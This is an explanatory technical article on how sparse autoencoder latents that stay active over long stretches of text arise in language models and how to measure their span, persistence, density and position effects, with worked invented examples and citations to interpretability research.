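# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features that stay active across long stretches of text

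## Sparse autoencoders and latents that stay active over long text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few components from a large set. Researchers hope that people can name what each component represents. Each component has a unit, called a latent, that sets how strongly the component is present at a given point in the text. Many latents are active on a single word or punctuation mark. Long-span latents stay active through a paragraph, a block of code or a whole document, and are inactive or nearly inactive in other texts.

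Latents that stay active over long text matter because much of what people want to learn from a model's internal state, such as the text's language, subject and document type, applies to whole passages. These latents are also easy to misinterpret. A latent that is active on every word of a French contract may track French, law, contracts, numbered clauses, or just distance from the start of the file, and examining that contract alone can't show which.

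Much of the literature calls the latents themselves "features". It is clearer to keep that word for a property that the model represents, because it is usually an open question whether a given latent corresponds to any such property.

### How one token comes to carry a whole document

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and sometimes fragments of a character. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the Arabic letter ث is split into two tokens. The context window is the longest run of tokens the model can process at once. For every token in the window, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector is a running total of what the layers so far have computed at that token.

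In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, while another part processes each token's vector separately. At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. After a few layers, the vector at the 400th token can reflect any of the first 400 tokens but not later ones.

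Halfway through a French court judgment, the word "le" by itself shows only that the text is probably French. But by then attention has moved information to that position from "tribunal" and "article", hundreds of tokens back. This information helps the model predict the next token, because judgments and novels continue differently. So the vector at "le" can contain a component for French legal text, and so can the vector at the comma after it.

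### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

An SAE takes in one such vector, $\mathbf{x}$, and nothing else. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the encoder computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

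Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the active latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number of latents, $F$, is usually far larger than the dimension of $\mathbf{x}$.

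With so many latents available, something has to keep most of them off. The older method is a penalty in the training loss. If the decoder directions have length one, the loss at a token is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents this way. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

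The newer method sets a hard limit on the number of active latents. A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies a variant of this rule to robot-control models. BatchTopK, now common for language models, keeps the $nk$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the 2,304-dimensional vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a budget of 20 active latents per token.

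Neither equation includes neighbouring tokens, but $\mathbf{x}$ already contains information about the context, so a latent can still represent "this is a French legal document". If the latent's encoder weights align with a component that the model adds to its vectors in French legal text, the latent will activate on a comma in a French judgment but not on the same comma in an English recipe. It cannot activate until enough of the text has appeared to identify the document as French and legal.

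### First sightings, 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of the 512 neurons in a toy one-layer transformer. One strong theme in their findings was "context features", latents that respond to a kind of text rather than to a word. They identified latents for Arabic script, Hebrew, French, DNA sequences and base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. The same team had earlier seen a single neuron that responded to base64, but with the SAE they found many units of this kind.

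The Arabic latent is the best documented. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. The latent was active on every token of one short passage, and when the researchers set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic that followed. So a latent can stay active over long spans of the documents it appears in and still be very rare in the corpus.

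Even in these clean cases, the latents did not always stay active throughout the text. The DNA latent sometimes missed the first few tokens of a sequence, as one would expect, since those tokens give little evidence that the text is DNA. The Arabic latent skipped the prefix "al-" in five of the examples, and a second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. In an SAE with only 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on all tokens of base64 strings. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired mainly on the letters in these strings, another mainly on the digits, and a third on strings that decode to ordinary text. Even for the same model and text, then, how long a latent stays active depends partly on how many latents the SAE has.

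A year later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the output of attention layers instead, in several models of up to 2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 Small. They found three families of latents in every model. Latents in the first family predict the repetition of an earlier phrase. Those in the second, which they called local context, are active for a short time and have a clear end. For example, the latent "in a question starting with 'Which'" ends at the question mark. Those in the third, long-range or high-level context, have no closing marker and are often active for almost the entire context.

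Their worked example of the third family is a latent from a two-layer model that responds to text about pets. To check this interpretation, they wrote a crude rule that marks every token after "dog", "pet", "canine" or another word on a hand-made list. When the latent was strongly active, the token nearly always satisfied the rule. They then traced the signal and found that the attention head that contributed most was copying information forward from the earlier pet words. For activations above 2, those words accounted for over 90% of the variance. This is the mechanism described above for French legal text, observed in a real but very small model.

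### The kinds reported so far

Both early studies used small models, and later work has added to the list. The evidence is uneven from one kind to the next.

The firmest interpretations of latents that stay active over long text are those based on language or script, because a program can decide from the characters alone whether a token is in Arabic, the standard example. Interpretations based on subject are the next firmest. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an ordinary per-token SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and had Claude describe each latent from its 25 strongest examples. Claude described one latent as neuroscience and brain-anatomy vocabulary "across entire responses".

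The closest to a clear example for blocks of code or markup is still the 2023 base64 latent, which stays active from the first character of a base64 string to the last. Base64 is encoded data, not a program, so it doesn't quite fit the category.

Latents for document type are harder to identify. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, report a latent in Gemma-2-2B for expressions of self-acceptance in personal-growth narratives, which is at least close to a genre. Their SAE carries each latent's signal forward from token to token at a learned rate, and this latent was among the slowest 1% to fade. Another latent in the same SAE is described as legal terms related to software licences, which looks just as much like a document type. However, it responds to stock phrases about "the License" as they occur and its signal fades almost at once, so a latent's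 description does not show how long it stays active.

The evidence is weakest for speaker turns. Der and colleagues also trained an SAE on the average of the model's vectors over a whole turn of a conversation. In one turn, the assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and a latent for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts was active. This latent describes the whole turn, but an SAE trained only on averages can hardly learn any other kind. On the same turn, the per-token SAE they trained for comparison had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error.

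Latents like those listed are probably a minority in ordinary SAEs. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 latents drawn at random from a BatchTopK SAE. For 17.2% of them, most of the strong examples shared a stable concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern would explain. This test concerns meaning and does not directly measure span, so the result is only indirect evidence of how common long-lasting latents are.

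### Why a long-span latent may flicker

The example texts for a supposedly document-wide latent plainly share a subject, but within each text the latent turns on and off in a pattern that readers can't explain. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a reason for this and thought it applied to many of the latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

A per-token SAE treats a window of text as a set of unrelated vectors, although neighbouring vectors constrain each other heavily. For example, the middle of a long English passage is never followed, one token later, by the middle of a long Chinese one. Most properties that people find interpretable hold equally across a whole region of text, but the loss applies the sparsity penalty at every token, so a latent for such a property is penalised throughout the region. Training might therefore favour localised latents over region-wide ones, or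 it might produce latents for region-wide properties that are active only where the gain in reconstruction exceeds the penalty. The second outcome is spurious localisation, because the latent switches on and off within the region even though the property holds throughout.

The first half of this argument seems weaker. A latent that is active for 500 tokens incurs the sparsity penalty 500 times, but it also improves the reconstruction 500 times, and a per-token loss weighs the two separately at each token. The repeated penalty is wasteful only compared with an autoencoder that could record the text's language once and retain it for later tokens.

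The half about flickering holds up better, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the model's vector at some token contains an amount $c$ of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and suppose for simplicity that no other active latent overlaps with it. The part of the loss that depends on this latent is $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

$$f = \max\left(0,\; c - \lambda/2\right)$$

The best activation is exactly zero when the amount of a property in the vector is below $\lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, which puts the cut-off at 2.5 in their normalised units. If the amount of "French legal text" were 3.5 at one token and 2.0 at the next (invented figures), the latent's activation would be 1.0 and then 0, although the model had represented the property at both tokens. A TopK rule has a similar effect by a different mechanism, because it sets a latent to zero wherever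 enough other latents have larger values. This may happen at a rare word that activates many latents of its own.

Three predictions follow. First, the texts that activate a latent most strongly should share a property of the whole text, but the positions where the latent is active within them should follow no readable rule. Second, where the latent is off, the model's vector should still have a raised projection onto the decoder direction. Luo and colleagues have since found that this projection stays raised for some time after a latent fires. Third, an SAE that could use earlier tokens should reach the same reconstruction with fewer active latents, because it could mark a change of language once, where the change becomes evident, without marking it again at later tokens.

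All of this was conjecture, without experiments or a worked-out design, and it came with a warning that an autoencoder able to look back might become as opaque as the model it was supposed to explain. Later observations fit the conjecture. Der and colleagues remark that conceptual latents in per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions. Bhalla and colleagues spliced together a passage of Newton's *Principia*, an exam question on genetics and a piece of the Bhagavad Gita. The active latents of a standard SAE changed at almost every token and gave little sign of where one text ended and the next began. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) state the starting premise formally: training an SAE amounts to assuming that concepts are independent across time, and language model activations violate that assumption.

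Scattered firing has other possible causes. A second latent may fire where the first doesn't, as with "al-" in Arabic. Or the model may hold the information unevenly across positions. Der and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the vector at a full stop contains a summary of the preceding sentence that other positions lack. In that case, a latent that fires mostly on full stops is not spurious, because its firing reflects where the model holds the information.

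### The order of work

A latent can stay active across a document for many reasons, so the order of tests matters. The first test measures where the latent turns on and off across many documents, because the software-licence latent shows that a description is a poor guide to span. The second test checks whether the latent tracks position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies latents that follow a token's distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence, and such a latent can stay on for a long stretch of text regardless of content. The third test checks whether the latent responds to particular tokens or formatting. Wang and colleagues argue that per-token training rewards wording and layout as well as meaning, so the French legal latent may only detect section signs and the word "article".

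A latent that passes these checks is worth testing for topic and genre on texts that separate the candidate properties, such as French novels, English contracts, and French contracts without numbered clauses. It makes sense to run these tests before writing and scoring an explanation, because the strongest examples of a latent usually share a language, a subject and a layout, and a language model given only those examples cannot tell which of these activates the latent.

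The last test is whether the latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could in theory reflect some regularity in the training text that the network never uses. To find out, an investigator has to change the latent's activation and see whether the output changes.

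## Measuring how long a latent stays active

Saying that a latent "stays on through a document" conflates four measurements, and a latent can score high on one and low on another. Activation density is the share of all tokens in a corpus on which the latent is active. Document share is the share of documents in which it is active at least once. Within-document share is the share of tokens in those documents on which it is active. Run length is the number of consecutive tokens on which it is active.

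An example with invented numbers illustrates the differences, and later sections return to it. The corpus has 400 documents of 500 tokens each: 100 court opinions, 100 newspaper reports of trials, 100 clinical case reports and 100 newspaper health stories. These groups cover two subjects, law and medicine, each in two kinds of writing, professional documents and journalism. The latent fires on 24,000 of the 200,000 tokens, a density of 12%. It fires in 182 documents, which contain 91,000 tokens, so it is active on about 26% of the tokens in those documents. Its activity forms 3,000 runs with a mean length of 8 tokens.

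Many other latents would have the same density:

| Latent | Activation density | Documents in which it fires | Share of tokens active in those documents | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at random everywhere | 12% | 400 | 12% | 1.1 tokens |
| The invented latent | 12% | 182 | 26% | 8 tokens |
| On throughout a few documents | 12% | 48 | 100% | 500 tokens |

If a latent fired independently at each token with probability 0.12, the chance of it not firing anywhere in a 500-token document would be $0.88^{500}$, or about 2 in $10^{28}$, so it would fire in all 400 documents. The invented latent doesn't fire in 218 of them, so something about the documents affects whether it fires. Density doesn't show this because it is an average over all tokens.

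Density also depends on the corpus. Adding 1,600 cookery articles of the same length, in which the latent never fires, lowers its density from 12% to 2.4%. It would then no longer count as a dense latent, although its behaviour in the original 400 documents has not changed.

Run length needs a baseline too, because even random firing produces some runs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses a normalised run length, the mean run length divided by the mean expected from independent firing. For a latent with density $p$, the expected run is $1/(1-p)$ tokens, here 1.14, so the invented latent scores 7.0. Part of that score arises because the latent doesn't fire in more than half of the documents. Within the documents where it does fire, its density is 26%, which gives an expected run of 1.36 tokens and a score of 5.9, so most of the clumping happens inside documents.

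A latent can have long runs because it tracks position, so a long run alone is not evidence of a topic or a genre. When researchers plotted normalised run lengths for dense latents in Gemma-2-2B, they had to leave out the latents that track distance from the start of the context, because those latents had much longer runs than the others.

### How much signal remains after a latent fires

Run length treats a latent as either on or off. Luo and colleagues instead measure how much of the latent's signal is left in the model's vector some number of tokens later. They take the projection $p_j^{(t)} = \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ of the vector at token $t$ onto the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one. The projection has a value at every token, including those where the latent is off. The empirical persistence of latent $j$ at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

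$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}$$

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its average when the latent fires, and the numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. A value of 1 means the full rise remains, and 0 means the projection is back at its average.

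Suppose the invented latent's projection averages 2 over all tokens, 6 on tokens where the latent is active, and 4 on tokens 50 places after an active one. Then $R_j(50) = (4-2)/(6-2) = 0.5$, so half of the signal remains 50 tokens later.

That 0.5 can arise in two ways. The latent may be on again at many of the later tokens, or the projection may stay raised at tokens where the latent is off. Counting how often the latent is on at the later tokens separates the two. With an overall average of 2 and a density of 12%, the projection must average about 1.5 where the latent is off. Suppose the latent is on at 30% of the tokens 50 places after an active one, with its usual projection of 6. For the average at that distance to be 4, the other 70% must average about 3.1, twice the normal level for "off". This is the pattern to expect from spurious localisation, where the property holds throughout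 but the latent switches on and off. If the off tokens had averaged 1.5, there would be no sign of it.

### Natural documents against spliced sentences

Some persistence would appear in almost any text, since neighbouring words belong to the same phrase. To find out how much depends on the document, Luo and colleagues built a shuffled control that keeps each sentence intact but removes the document around it. They took sentences from different documents in the Pile, a large, mostly English corpus of papers, web pages, books and code, and joined them so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same document.

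They ran the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open research model, at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. For each model they trained a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns a small set of latents for general features inside a larger set. Median persistence stayed clearly above zero even at 512 tokens in natural text, but fell to roughly zero well before that in spliced text. They fitted each decline with a power law, $\tau^{-\beta}$, and found $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. On those fits, persistence falls by about a fifth with each doubling of the lag in natural text and by nearly half in spliced text.

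This is good evidence that ordinary SAE latents carry document-level information, but the control doesn't separate it from paragraph-level information. Splicing at every sentence breaks up paragraphs as well as documents, so a latent that tracks paragraphs would also lose its persistence. Splicing whole paragraphs from different documents would distinguish the two.

The results also depend on which tokens and latents are counted. A token counts towards $R_j(\tau)$ only if at least $\tau$ more tokens follow it. Luo and colleagues cut documents at 1,024 tokens, so their figure for lag 512 uses only firings in the first half of the window. In the invented corpus, where documents have 500 tokens, a lag of 512 is impossible and a lag of 400 would use only the first 100 tokens of each document. Luo and colleagues also kept only latents that fired at least 256 times, had at least 64 usable firings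 at every lag, and showed a measurable rise in projection when active. In one run on 128 documents, the minimum of 256 firings excluded latents with a density below about 0.2%, which could include a latent for a rare script that stays active for pages.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, checked the link between persistence and document structure on artificial data whose structure they knew. They trained a small transformer on 32-token sequences, each generated from a tree of hidden variables in which higher variables govern longer stretches. They then measured autocorrelation, the average similarity between the model's vectors at two positions a given distance apart. A hidden variable contributed to the similarity only when both positions lay within the stretch it governed, and these contributions accounted for 55 to 95% of the total.

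Nobody knows the hidden variables in real text, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE latents as a stand-in. Layers whose latents persisted longer also had stronger autocorrelation, and both increased with depth. Removing the persistent latents from the vectors lowered the autocorrelation. Measured persistence therefore depends on the layer as well as the model, and the same property of a document may look short-lived in an early layer but long-lived in a later one. Autocorrelation can't replace $R_j(\tau)$ because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it adds up all the features, so two texts can have the same autocorrelation for different reasons.

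### Do past activations help to rebuild later vectors?

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the persisting signal contains anything the SAE misses. At each token, they added the latents' activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the SAE's reconstruction, multiplying each activation by a weight fitted for that latent. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the reconstruction error on 100 others.

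The correction reduced reconstruction error slightly. On Pythia-160M, it removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error and 0.61% of the Matryoshka SAE's at lag 1, and 0.22% and 0.13% at lag 32. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed about 0.40% at lag 1 and 0.02% at lag 16. With weights refitted on activations from the shuffled corpus, the correction made the reconstruction slightly worse. Between 76% and 91% of the lag-1 weights were positive, depending on the model and the SAE, so a latent's firing usually predicts that the next vector contains more of the latent's direction than the SAE's reconstruction does.

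These gains are small. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so the gain at lag 1 is roughly a thousandth of the total variance. This is not surprising, because the vector at each token already contains information from the earlier text that the SAE could use. The positive weights fit the idea that latents switch off too early. But the experiment provides little evidence about whole documents, because its lags stop at 32 tokens and its control replaces the preceding text with unrelated text, which removes the current phrase and sentence as well as the document. $R_j(\tau)$ is better evidence for persistence over hundreds of tokens.

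### Firing in two parts of the same document

Wang and colleagues ask a simpler question: if a latent fires in one stretch of a document, does it fire in the next stretch too? Their persistence lift for a latent $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = P(\text{fires in both chunks, same document}) - P(\text{fires in both chunks, different documents})$$

A chunk is a run of consecutive tokens. Chunks from different documents have the same lengths as chunks from the same document, so length cannot cause the difference. A latent that is active everywhere fires in both chunks of every pair, whether or not they share a document, so its lift is zero.

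In the invented corpus, each of the 400 documents splits into two halves of 250 tokens. The latent fires in 175 first halves and 175 second halves, including both halves of 168 documents. It fires only in the first half of seven documents and only in the second half of another seven, for a total of 182 documents, as before. The probability that it fires in both halves of the same document is $168/400 = 0.42$. For a first half and a second half from different documents, the probability is $(175/400)^2 \approx 0.19$. The lift is the difference, 0.23.

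Whether 0.23 is large depends on how often the latent fires. If a latent fires in a share $q$ of chunks and is perfectly consistent within documents, it fires in both halves of a share $q$ of documents, and its lift is $q - q^2$. This is the maximum lift for a given $q$. It peaks at 0.25 when $q = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero for both rare and common latents. For the invented latent, $q$ is 0.4375 and the maximum is 0.246, so its lift is 93% of the maximum. A latent that fires in 1% of chunks would score only 0.0099 even if it were perfectly consistent. Subtracting the shuffled pairs removes the advantage of latents that are always on, but it leaves this bias against rare ones. Wang and colleagues compare training methods by the average lift over a whole SAE, which gives most weight to latents that fire moderately often. For a single latent, it makes sense to divide the lift by its maximum.

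Wang and colleagues also run each chunk through the model separately, with positions restarted and no attention between chunks. This shows whether each chunk contains enough evidence by itself to activate the latent. The invented counts come from whole documents, where attention can carry information from the first half into the second. Suppose a court opinion names the court at the top and spends its second half on the facts of a car accident. In a whole-document run, the latent might stay active during the facts because the model can still attend to the heading. When the second half runs alone, the heading is missing and the latent may stay off. A latent with high lift only in whole-document runs may still be a good document-level latent that depends on evidence from the opening.

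### Choices that change the answer

Run length is the most fragile of the measures because one missing token splits a run in two. Suppose that 1,000 of the gaps between the invented latent's runs are a single token long. Filling them in leaves 2,000 runs covering 25,000 tokens. The mean run length grows from 8 tokens to 12.5, while density rises only from 12% to 12.5%. Such gaps can depend on the SAE's activation threshold. After training, the BatchTopK SAEs of Luo and colleagues compare each latent's value with a fixed threshold estimated during training, and a slightly lower threshold would close many short gaps. A run length is easier to trust when it is reported with the threshold and a second run length calculated with single-token gaps filled in.

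Other latents can also cause a gap in a latent's activity. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an ideally trained SAE, no latent can be active only when another is. Consider a broad latent for legal text and a narrow one for case citations, which occur only inside legal text. To avoid having the narrow latent fire only alongside the broad one, training tends to switch the broad latent off at citations and let the narrow one represent both. The broad latent's runs then break at every citation, even though the citations are part of the legal text. This result applies to the exact minimum of the training loss, which real encoders only approximate. Dorrell finds that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on more distant data, which is a reason to measure span on text like the SAE's training text as well as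 on a special-purpose corpus.

Using the projection avoids both kinds of gap, since it does not depend on the threshold or on which of the competing latents activated. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* favors projections for similar reasons when looking for position latents. But projections are more affected than activations by other features that point partly the same way. If a latent for medical vocabulary has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the invented latent's, then an activation of 5 on the medical latent adds 1.5 to the invented latent's projection. The projection would stay raised through a clinical report even if the property the invented latent represents were absent. Reporting both the projection and the activation is safer, as is checking which other latents are active where the projection is high and the latent is off.

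Window length matters most for measures that record only whether a latent fired somewhere in a chunk. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will appear in 28% of 32-token chunks but in 99% of 512-token chunks, so the lift at 512 tokens can be only slight. Wang and colleagues use chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. For a single latent, computing the lift at each length and seeing where it fades is more informative than pooling the lengths.

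The order of pooling and thresholding affects whether a latent counts as active in a chunk. For ordinary SAEs, Wang and colleagues threshold each token and then average, so a latent counts as active if it fires on even one token. For their own SAEs, which work on chunks, they average the model's vectors and then threshold. With the same encoder and threshold, averaging first is stricter, because an average can't exceed the threshold unless at least one token does. For example, a latent that responds strongly to the single word "plaintiff" might count as active under the first rule but not the second.

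Another of their tests shows how much this can matter. They took a latent that detects backtracking (passages in which someone revises a plan) from the ordinary BatchTopK SAE and scored each document by the latent's highest activation on any single token. They then rescored the documents with the same latent, this time averaging its activations over 128-token chunks and taking the strongest chunk, and reset the detection cutoff to match. With the new scoring, the latent found 31 percentage points fewer of the real backtracking passages but correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that contained the usual cue words without any backtracking.

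### Are dense latents an artefact of training?

At 12%, the invented latent counts as dense in its corpus. Dense latents have had a poor reputation, partly because they are hard to interpret, and some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to remove them. If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, there would be little point in asking what one tracks.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this directly. The researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents' decoder directions. They set the component of the model's activations in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the experiment for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

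With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned very few dense latents, while in the control it learned about as many as before. If training always produced a few latents that are on all the time, it should have formed new ones from the remaining directions. It mostly did not, so the density comes from something in the model's vectors. Longer training did not remove dense latents. Their number settled within roughly the first 100,000 steps and then stayed level.

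The researchers ran this test on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, where many dense latents concern the next word to be output, such as its first letter. They did not repeat the retraining in the middle layers, which contain most of the dense latents that fire on long chunks of text, so the result may not hold for those latents. The test also treats the dense latents as a group, so it shows that the subspace is real but not whether any particular latent in it matches one property.

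Dense latents have a second peculiarity, which affects how to measure them. They tend to come in antipodal pairs, two latents whose directions are almost exactly opposite. The researchers scored this by multiplying two cosine similarities, one between the latents' encoder weights and one between their decoder directions, and taking the highest product for each latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\left(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j\right)\cdot\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

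If both similarities are close to $-1$, the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked for such duplicates and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two types of SAE.

The pairs arise because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity along one direction $\mathbf{d}$ that is $+3$ at some tokens and $-3$ at others. A latent with direction $\mathbf{d}$ can only rebuild the positive values, so the SAE needs another with direction $-\mathbf{d}$ for the negative ones. The two should never be on together, because activations of 5 and 2 would rebuild the same vector as 3 and 0 at a higher sparsity penalty. Their densities therefore add up to at most 100%. Dorrell derives such pairs from the training objective in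 a toy case where the data vary along a single direction. This fits with the retraining experiment, since the SAE splits a direction already present in the model into two latents.

A latent's "off" stretches may therefore be its partner's "on" stretches. In some middle-layer pairs, the active latent often switches when the text moves to a new topic or entity. Run lengths for one latent would then describe only half of a signal, while the projection, which can go negative, would show all of it. So it's worth computing $s_i$ for any dense latent before interpreting its gaps. The invented latent's highest score is 0.1, so it has no partner and its gaps are not another latent's runs.

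The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse features and that others span the right subspace without aligning with any one property in it.

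## Checking for position effects

A latent that only tracks distance from the start of the context window can look like a topic feature. For example, a latent might turn on at the 300th token and stay on to the end, whatever the text is about. In a corpus of 2,000-token court judgments and 250-token news items, it will be active for about 1,700 tokens in a row in every judgment and never in the news. Its persistence will be high, because 50 tokens after an active token it is nearly always still active. All its strongest examples will be legal, so the label "legal documents" would seem to fit its behaviour in this corpus.

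Luo and colleagues' spliced text provides an early check for position effects. Spliced text still has a 300th token, so a latent that follows window position should stay persistent there, while a latent for a subject should not. The median persistence fell to roughly zero, so window position can't explain the typical latent. Individual latents could still follow position, so each one needs its own check.

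### Window, document, paragraph and sentence

"Position" can mean a token's distance from the start of the window, the document, the paragraph or the sentence. The first two distances are often equal. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, putting each document in its own window and truncating it to 1,024 tokens. Data in this form can't show whether a latent's activation depends on distance from the start of the window or from the start of the document.

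Other pipelines pack their data by joining documents end to end, with a separator token between them, and cutting the result into windows of equal length. If a window begins with a 500-token document and a separator, the 600th token of the window is the 99th token of the second document. This difference helps separate the effects of window position and document position. But a window can begin halfway through a document, so a latent for early window positions will sometimes fire in the middle of a text. And unless the pipeline blocks attention between documents, tokens in the second document can carry information from the first, so a latent for French law may stay active for a while after a French judgment ends. It helps to record both positions for every token and whether attention can cross document boundaries.

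The first token of the window needs separate treatment. It can attend only to itself, and in many models its vector is far longer than any other. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 Small this vector was more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. The usual explanation is that attention heads with nothing useful to copy put their attention on this token.

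Such a long vector distorts measurements. If it is ten times the normal length and has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to a latent's decoder direction, its projection onto that direction is as large as that of an ordinary vector pointing exactly along it. With one document per window, the latent may then appear to detect document openings. He and colleagues put a beginning-of-text marker before every document and excluded the vectors at that marker from SAE training. Their latents have no reliable meaning there, so later measurements should exclude the marker too. Without a marker, the oversized vector can occur at the document's first word, which should then be excluded instead.

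### Position latents in GPT-2 Small

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in SAEs they had trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The same few appeared repeatedly, and three of the four densest tracked position. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the window. The next, at about 35%, grew stronger towards the beginning, except on the first token. The third, at about 30%, had large activations only on the first token, nearly all between 14.6 and 14.8. Its many small activations elsewhere followed no clear pattern, and the researchers suspected they were interference from the first-token direction. The fourth, at about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation.

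The windows in this work held 64 tokens, about a paragraph, so "late" means around the 50th token. A latent that is active for the last 25 tokens of a window could be mistaken for one that responds to the paragraph's subject. The two densest latents also seemed to have more signal than their activity showed, and the researchers thought the TopK rule was probably setting their weaker values to zero. A position latent can therefore have gaps in its activity, so gaps don't rule out a position effect.

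Position latents need not be dense, either. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* reports SAEs trained on the inputs to "previous-token heads", attention heads that look at the token just before the current one and so depend heavily on position. In a toy two-layer model, almost every latent was tied to a single position, and for most latents the 2,000 strongest activations all came from the same position in the window. In GPT-2 Small, each latent was active across 10 to 20 positions, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity penalty did not narrow that range. Removing every latent above 10% density would leave latents like these in place.

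Position is easiest to isolate before the first layer. There, GPT-2 Small's residual stream is simply the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. The vocabulary is finite, so one can run an SAE on every combination of token and position and give each latent a position score:

$$p_i = \max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{token}}\left[f_i(\text{token}, t)\right]$$

One way to check a latent for position effects is to average its activation over all tokens at each position and take the highest average. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on windows of 128 tokens, only about 50 latents stand out on this measure. The first few positions have their own latents, while each later latent covers a range of positions. Almost none of these latents also respond to particular tokens. The count comes from a few days of informal work in 2024, but the setting is so simple that it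 is probably about right.

Outside this setting, a latent with an activation of 5 on every token at every position would score 5, even though position doesn't affect it. The clean split between position and meaning may also not hold in later layers, where the vectors mix position with context and a single latent may respond to both. Before the first layer, attention hasn't yet moved any information between tokens, so no latent could represent a document.

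### What happens past the training length

The same SAE fails on tokens after the 128th. GPT-2 Small has a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and the SAE's training covered only the first 128. Its position latents respond as if late tokens came much earlier in the window. Latents for particular tokens also misfire. One that should fire on arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep". SAEs for the later layers were trained on windows of the same length and also get much worse on longer ones. Performance drops most in the early layers, while the SAE at the end of the model holds up until about the 200th token.

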